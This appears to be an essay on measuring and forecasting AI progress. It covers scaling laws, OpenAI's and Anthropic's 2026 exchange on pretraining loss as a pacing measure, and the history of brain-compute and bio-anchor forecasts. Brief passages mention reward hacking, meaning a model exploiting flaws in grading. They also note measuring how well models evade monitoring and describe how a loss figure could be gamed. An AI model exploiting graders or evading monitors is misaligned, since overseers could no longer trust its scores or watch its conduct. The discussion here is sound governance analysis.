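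Loss is also closely tied to resources. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later helped found Anthropic, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, training data and computing power increase. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The best-known version comes from the team that built Chinchilla, which fitted this formula in 2022:

Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

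N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, which gives these predictions:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.18 | 0.49 |
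| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss above the floor. (Researchers at Epoch AI later reanalysed the data and got somewhat different constants but a curve of the same general shape.) In Altman's formula, each hundredfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence. If both are right, loss is not an even scale of ability, because a given fall in loss corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence when the loss is already low.

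The floor also depends on the text. Computer code is full of brackets and repeated names, so a model's loss on code is usually lower than on ordinary prose. We can therefore conclude little from a loss of 0.9 unless we know what text it was measured on.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for loss as a shared measure of AI models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge body of data. He concluded that the best way to understand progress in AI is to track how quickly the compressors improve. He wants companies to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform common safety standards. They would agree on limits set by loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once they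 could monitor and understand their models to an agreed standard.

Pachocki started the process by publishing OpenAI's figures. They are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company keeps out of its training data. OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

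| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki expects further changes | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 |

These differences look small because loss is an average per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable (e¹⁵).

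Pachocki's proposal needs loss to be only a proxy for intelligence, although his remark about where the intelligence comes from sounds like a claim that the two are the same thing. Companies could use loss to pace themselves even if intelligence is something else, as long as dangerous abilities do not rise much while loss stays the same.

OpenAI's own curve gives a reason to doubt that prediction loss and ability move together. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Meanwhile, OpenAI's models went from struggling with school mathematics to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length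 before answering. The timing of progress across the industry fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

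A sudden change like this might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The commenter argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. The commenter treats this as a baseline that other explanations should have to improve on, without claiming to know that it happened. That seems reasonable, since the curve comes from one company and only a few of its points fall after the bend.

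The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the average surprise per token. In the example above, the model's total surprise at "Dogs chase cats" was 6 bits over three tokens. If "chase cats" were a single token, the total would still be 6 bits, but the average would rise from 2 bits to 3. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary tends to make tokens longer, so without a correction, the change would hide some real improvement after GPT-4.

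Mowshowitz still considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures. Unlike training compute, loss also reflects better training methods. McCandlish revealed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models would fall below California's compute threshold.

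### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, so loss and capability improved together in that case.

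Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool". For example, developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, and it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. But that independence is a drawback if the aim is to limit what the finished model can do. Kaplan compared loss with an index of general ability to show how much loss leaves out.

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho and colleagues designed to compare models that have taken different tests. They give each model one number for capability. Each benchmark gets a number for difficulty and another, its slope, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score, if the lowest possible score is zero, is then

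score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent, and one at 170 should score 95 percent. A computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, old models tested only on easy benchmarks can be compared with new ones tested only on hard benchmarks. The original work covered about 200 models.

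The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic adds its own private benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number oversimplifies a model's abilities and that the index can overrate models trained to do well on particular benchmarks.

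The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons show that loss is not the same as the intelligence of a finished model, at least if intelligence includes the abilities that benchmarks test.

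Prediction loss may still be a useful proxy for the intelligence of base models. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. On that view, o1 did not acquire much new knowledge after pretraining but became much better at using what it had. Pachocki could say that a lower loss raises the limit on what later training can achieve. This may well be true, but a company that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous needs to know how close the model has come to that limit.

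Kaplan's second objection is that companies can shift their loss figures by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Even figures reported honestly are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan suggested comparing only the slopes of the curves. That helps, but slopes also depend on token length. A company whose tokens are 10 percent longer would report both a higher loss and a steeper fall. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this problem. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and probably an outsider to keep it secret.

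Kaplan's third objection was that companies could agree to a limit on loss and still improve their models by scaling up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to worry is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which the model can sometimes get by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so this objection applies mainly to a limit on loss alone.

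Kaplan proposed that companies track how capable their models are overall, how well the models can evade monitoring, and how much they are speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which The Rupture Brief noted was missing from OpenAI's proposals. Each of the three measures would need its own definition, and evasion of monitoring and the effect on AI research are much harder to reduce to one number than loss is.

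### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

The exchange left open how quickly models would improve if their loss stopped falling. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, estimated this from models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), he used every open reasoning model that had an ECI score and a base model he could test, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

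Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text that none of the models could have seen in training, and corrected for their different tokens. He then fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a finished model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = constant − (weight × loss) + (6.9 × years since the starting date)

The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the scores. Its last term implies that if two models have base models with the same loss and one comes out a year later, the later one should score about 6.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period the best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so 6.9 points is 52 percent of that yearly gain, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

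If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. Over two years, the ability of the best models would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov doesn't see that as a reason to reject the limit, since a smaller slowdown may be better than none and could even be the right size.

Ivanov also checked whether the choice of test text mattered. Critics of OpenAI's curve had objected that newer models train on more code, which might lower their loss on code without making them more intelligent in general. He used three collections, one of web text, one of code and one of other material. The losses were strongly correlated across the three, and the estimate changed little from one to another. Restricting the data to models from a single company changed it more, though the margin of error still included 52 percent.

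The largest uncertainty is whether the result applies to the most advanced models, whose companies don't release their weights. Ivanov says it may not. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1 in about seven months and gained 15.5 points on Anthropic's index, more than twice what the formula predicts for a year at a fixed loss. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests, but it suggests that a new post-training method can raise scores much more than the average year's refinements.

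The companies in the study were free to lower their loss. Under a limit, they would move people and computing power into post-training, and ability at a fixed loss might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov therefore calls a halving the most that a limit could achieve. Companies good at pretraining are probably also good at post-training, so some of the benefit that the formula assigns to lower loss may come from better post-training, which a limit on loss would not stop.

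Ivanov set aside the possibility of cheating, but his extreme example of it was a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a single "zebra" in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, even if it can prove theorems and run a company. A high loss therefore does not guarantee low ability, however reliable the correlation has been among models that nobody built to defeat it.

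An inspector would notice an infinite loss, but a company could inflate the loss less obviously by adding a meaningless token to its model's vocabulary and having the model give it half of the probability at every step. This would halve the probability of every real token, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5. To use the model, the company would block the meaningless token, which restores the original probabilities. An evaluator with full access to the model would find this quickly, but one who saw only the reported loss couldn't detect it.

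### Which abilities appear at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different complaint about OpenAI's curve, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If that is true, researchers learned only afterwards that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of roughly 0.76, and they cannot reliably tell what will appear at 0.70. Yudkowsky is objecting to the use of loss to forecast abilities, which loss might still track well in hindsight.

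When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported accurately predicting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had also predicted from smaller runs how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task about judging past decisions, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

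One reason for the difficulty is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Take a mathematical text of 1,000 tokens in which only five require real insight. If a model raises the probability of those five from 1 percent to 90 percent, its total loss over the text falls by 5 × ln 90, or 22.5, and its average loss falls by 0.0225. That is about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. But the average would fall by the same amount if the model learned no mathematics and multiplied the probability of every token by about 1.02.

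Another reason is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. The table below shows a task with 20 steps, all equally hard, where a single mistake ruins the result.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average surprise per step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

The surprise falls by about half between the first two rows, but the model still nearly always fails. Between the second and third rows it falls by less, yet the model goes from failing most of the time to succeeding more often than not. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparently sudden abilities follow this pattern, and that they improve gradually when researchers give credit for partly correct answers. That makes the abilities less mysterious, but a user who needs the whole task done still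 sees a jump. To predict when it will come, a forecaster has to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the model is at each.

On multiple-choice tests, the result also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30 percent and no other option more than 25 percent, so it answers correctly. After more training, it gives the right option 40 percent, which lowers its loss on that answer. But if it now gives one wrong option 45 percent, it answers incorrectly. Loss on the correct answer doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, and that division is hard to predict.

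Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by using a general measure of ability instead of loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods by checking how well they predicted results that were already known. Some of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general score, such as an Elo rating based on people's comparisons of models' answers, and then use it to predict the benchmark score. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used one of these two-step methods to forecast that the best systems would solve 87 percent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best published scores by then were about 81 percent.

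That is a good forecast, but it concerned an existing test on which models already scored well above zero. Solving an open mathematical problem was harder to forecast, because no model had done it and there was no trend to extend. Pachocki expects further changes at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a forecast of this harder kind. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured, a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. The result will be evidence about loss only if somebody writes down in advance which abilities should appear, since leading models will surely be able to do something new by then whatever their loss.

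## Predicting human-level machines from hardware

Pachocki's forecast extends a curve of measured losses. Forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s had no such curve, so they extended the falling price of computing power instead. Their argument usually went like this:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of N operations per second.
2. A computer needs about N operations per second to do what a brain does.
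3. At the present rate of progress, $1,000 will buy N operations per second in year T.
4. By then, somebody will have produced the software.
5. So machines will match people in about year T.

The first three steps amount to only a necessity claim. If they are right, no affordable machine will match people before year T, but T could pass without such a machine appearing. The fourth step turns this into a proxy claim by assuming that ability keeps up with hardware.

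Even the second step is less certain than it looks, because studying the brain can at best show that N operations are enough. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows that this many are enough, but not whether a better design would need half as many.

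### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked out N from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Engineers had already programmed robots to do something like its job, so he could compare the two. He measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
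- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, which comes to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third might have seemed plausible too.

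The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target. Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he asked when a machine costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough. A typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, 1/200,000 of the target, so computing power had to double 17.6 times. If it doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing, it would reach the target in 2016. Doubling every 18 months would take until 2024, and doubling every two years until 2033. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the target before 2030.

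He had evidence for the fourth step too. Vision programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch with 10, and a road with 100. He also attributed AI's long record of disappointment to slow computers. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers AI researchers used became much cheaper but hardly any faster, staying at around 1 MIPS. Once their power began to double every year, programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer cars.

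### How far apart the estimates are

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, questioned the step from retina to brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, fewer than Moravec's multiplier of 100,000 suggests. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be too low, but a smaller multiplier would imply that it was too high. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, since two small neurons use no more of the body's resources than one neuron twice the size. Sandberg also made a separate estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, by counting signals between small groups of neurons in the cortex.

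Kurzweil estimated the human brain's processing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much processing power in about twenty years. His 1999 book had put the date at 2020. He allowed more time for the software, predicting that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029. He later dated the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, to 2045.

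Estimates of memory disagree even more. Moravec gave each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) one byte, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer instead measured what people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took multiple-choice tests. To allow for guessing, he compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Whatever the material, people retained about two bits for each second of study. Over seventy years of waking life, that comes to about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes, close to the figure Turing used in 1950.

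Moravec's figure is about 270,000 times as large as Landauer's, but the two figures measure different things. Landauer made this clear in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His tests didn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle, or the machinery a brain needs to use its memories.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain can do:

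| Method | How it works | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between neurons and the operations needed to model each one | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Scale up Moravec's retina figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from the retina | Scale up neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Scale up networks that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
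| Limit | Ask how many standard operations physics allows on the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move data internally | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, this gives the range in the table. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and sees an under 10 percent chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹. The limit method is weaker than it sounds because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's.

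The disagreement looks hopeless, but exponential growth makes it smaller when we convert it into years. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³. From that starting point, the dates are:

| FLOP/s needed | Affordable for $1,000 if power per dollar doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
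|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's main range) | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2023 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 2027 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2031 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 2033 | 2047 |
| 10²¹ | 2047 | 2073 |

If two estimates of the brain differ by a factor of ten thousand, the predicted dates therefore differ by 13 years at the faster growth rate and 27 years at the slower one. The choice of growth rate affects the prediction about as much as the choice of brain estimate. Recent progress has been closer to the slower rate.

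### Whether software follows

McCarthy thought forecasts of human-level machines should not be based on hardware. He wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?* that programs already had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities depended on which mental mechanisms their designers understood. He said most AI researchers believed that AI needed fundamentally new ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level machines would arrive. His example was Go, which programs still played badly in 2007. He attributed this to researchers not understanding how people divide a position into parts, and called it a "scandalous weakness".

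Moravec thought McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. In his view, most of what makes people clever is unconscious and needs enormous computing power. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he accepted that the hardware of the day might be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

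We can test McCarthy's claim that the computers of 1977 were fast enough by using Qwen 3.8 27B, the laptop model from earlier. The leading supercomputer of that time, the Cray-1, could perform 160 million operations per second. Qwen needs about 54 billion operations for each word-piece, so a Cray-1 would take between five and six minutes to write one, and holding the parameters would take the memory of about 1,700 Crays. A patient user would eventually get the same answers. Training a model of this size on 15 trillion word-pieces, however, takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a Cray-1 about 480 million years. McCarthy may have been nearly right about the computing power needed to run an intelligent program, but the only successful way we know of finding such a program needs far more.

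The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on fast computers. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, so there was no particular reason to expect faster hardware to solve them. Hanson also asked whether Moravec's theory implied that funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

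Moravec answered with a simple model. Suppose 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers have to wait 20 years for enough computing power. If funders kept only the best ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, those ten would have enough power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in time, because discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He therefore thought computing power limited the pace of progress under the conditions of his time, but was not sufficient on its own.

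The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that better hardware would not produce better software, because large programs are "brittle" and hard to change without breaking something. Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), published by Edge, that he would not defend all software. He expected the software of intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he said was much further along than most people realised.

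Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed that expectation in a 2011 article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045. They described a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared a brain scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which is not enough to simulate flight without knowledge of how the parts work together.

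Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain, which makes the design smaller than many commercial programs. He had made a similar argument in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). This means that a compact design exists, but it could still be hard to find, like the short combination of a safe. The genome also describes a newborn's brain, which needs years of experience to become an adult's.

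AI Impacts judged that neither side could settle the matter without better measurements of progress in brain science and AI. Developers succeeded mostly by the third route, building from scratch. The code that defines a language model is short, as Kurzweil's argument suggests, and training fills in the rest. But nobody copied that code from a brain, and researchers still understand only a little of how the trained models work. The complexity brake may well apply to understanding the brain, but developers didn't need that understanding.

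### From running a brain to training one

Training answers part of the software objection because it turns data and computation into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Forecasters can therefore include some of the difficulty of producing the software by estimating training compute, which is much greater than the compute needed to run the trained system. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith's full report, mentions an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

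Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a 2020 forecast around this difference. She asked when somebody would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she made several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. She called these guesses "anchors":

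- **Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up. Cotra raised this figure because machines learn less efficiently than children.
- **Evolution.** Evolution had to "train" the brain first. Cotra put the computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons appeared at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- **Neural networks.** Take a network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain does, and estimate from existing networks how many examples it would need. The answer depends on how long each example lasts. If the network finds out within a second whether it did well, training is fairly cheap. If it has to wait a year, as someone running a business might, each example costs about 30 million times as much.
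- **Genome.** Assume that the network has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and that each example takes a long time.

Cotra combined these with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median estimate earlier, to 2040.

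Alexander returned to the forecast four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in the forecast and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update with newer data from Epoch AI. The forecasters had expected "effective compute", which combines more computing with better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. However, they expected methods to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the figure in the newer data was 200 percent.

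Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². The time needed to cover it is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth).

Growth of 3.6-fold a year gives a date 21.6 years after 2020, or about 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold gives 11.7 years, or about 2032. (Davidson's model also lets AI speed up its own development, and with the corrected growth rates it gives 2030.) By comparison, a thousandfold error in the compute needed would move the date by only about five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one.

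Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a result that nobody has achieved. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the model's forecast was also overconfident because it used single values for some growth rates where it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI arriving by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

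### Yudkowsky's case against biology

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. It opens with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which projected strong AI for about 2010, and ends with Cotra's report. Yudkowsky argued that a brain and an AI would use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from the other's consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

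He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, and no one could calculate in advance how much computing power those would need.

A good answer to the 20-watt example is that training compute has predicted the performance of neural networks fairly well, whereas power consumption has never predicted what a program can do. But this defends only the use of compute to measure progress, not the use of the brain to estimate how much compute is enough, which was Yudkowsky's main target.

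Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in 2021 that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. If even a very expensive method would probably become affordable this century, then AI probably won't take much longer than that. This seems a fair use of the model, and a much more modest one than using its median as a forecast.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and depend heavily on compute. He thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. Training models to reason at length was an important change, though Alexander doesn't think it was big enough to count as one. He also finds that the anchors mattered surprisingly little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and keeping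 only the most plausible one would barely have changed the forecast.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the compute requirement was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

Some arithmetic supports this criticism. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the six years from 2020 to 2026 cover about 6.2 of Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude, just over half. Systems that prove famous conjectures seem much more than halfway from GPT-3 to transformative AI, so the requirement may have been far too high. But if methods improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the six years cover about 9.3 orders of magnitude, and the requirement looks much more plausible. We can't tell how wrong the anchors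 were without knowing how fast methods improved.

### The forecasts in December 2026

If hardware were the only obstacle, the largest computers should have matched people long ago. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP Human Equivalent Processing Power* put a $30 million IBM Blue Gene above 10¹⁴ operations per second and predicted that Roadrunner, then still being designed, would reach 10¹⁵, which it did in 2008.

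| Operations per second | Whose estimate of the brain | Fastest supercomputer reached it | What AI could do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2005 | Driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | 2008 | Programs translated web pages roughly |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2013 | Neural networks were becoming good at naming objects in photographs |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 2018 | Programs beat Go champions but couldn't sustain a sensible conversation |

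Moravec could fairly reply that he had never expected supercomputers to match people, because their owners had better uses for them. His forecast for home computers has done well. In 2025 a graphics card with a list price of about $2,000, roughly what $1,000 was worth in 1998, performed about 10¹⁴ ordinary arithmetic operations per second. That is his figure for the brain, five years before his deadline. (The card's speed is less general than the speed he measured, though. The main processor of a good home computer still manages less than a million MIPS, under a hundredth of his target.)

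He was also right that companies would train software on big computers and then copy it to many smaller ones, although he underestimated how big the computers would be. Machines didn't gain abilities in quite the order he expected. He pictured human skills as a landscape that rising water would slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines can now prove theorems, but they can also handle a good deal of conversation, while nobody has yet built a robot with a person's all-round dexterity.

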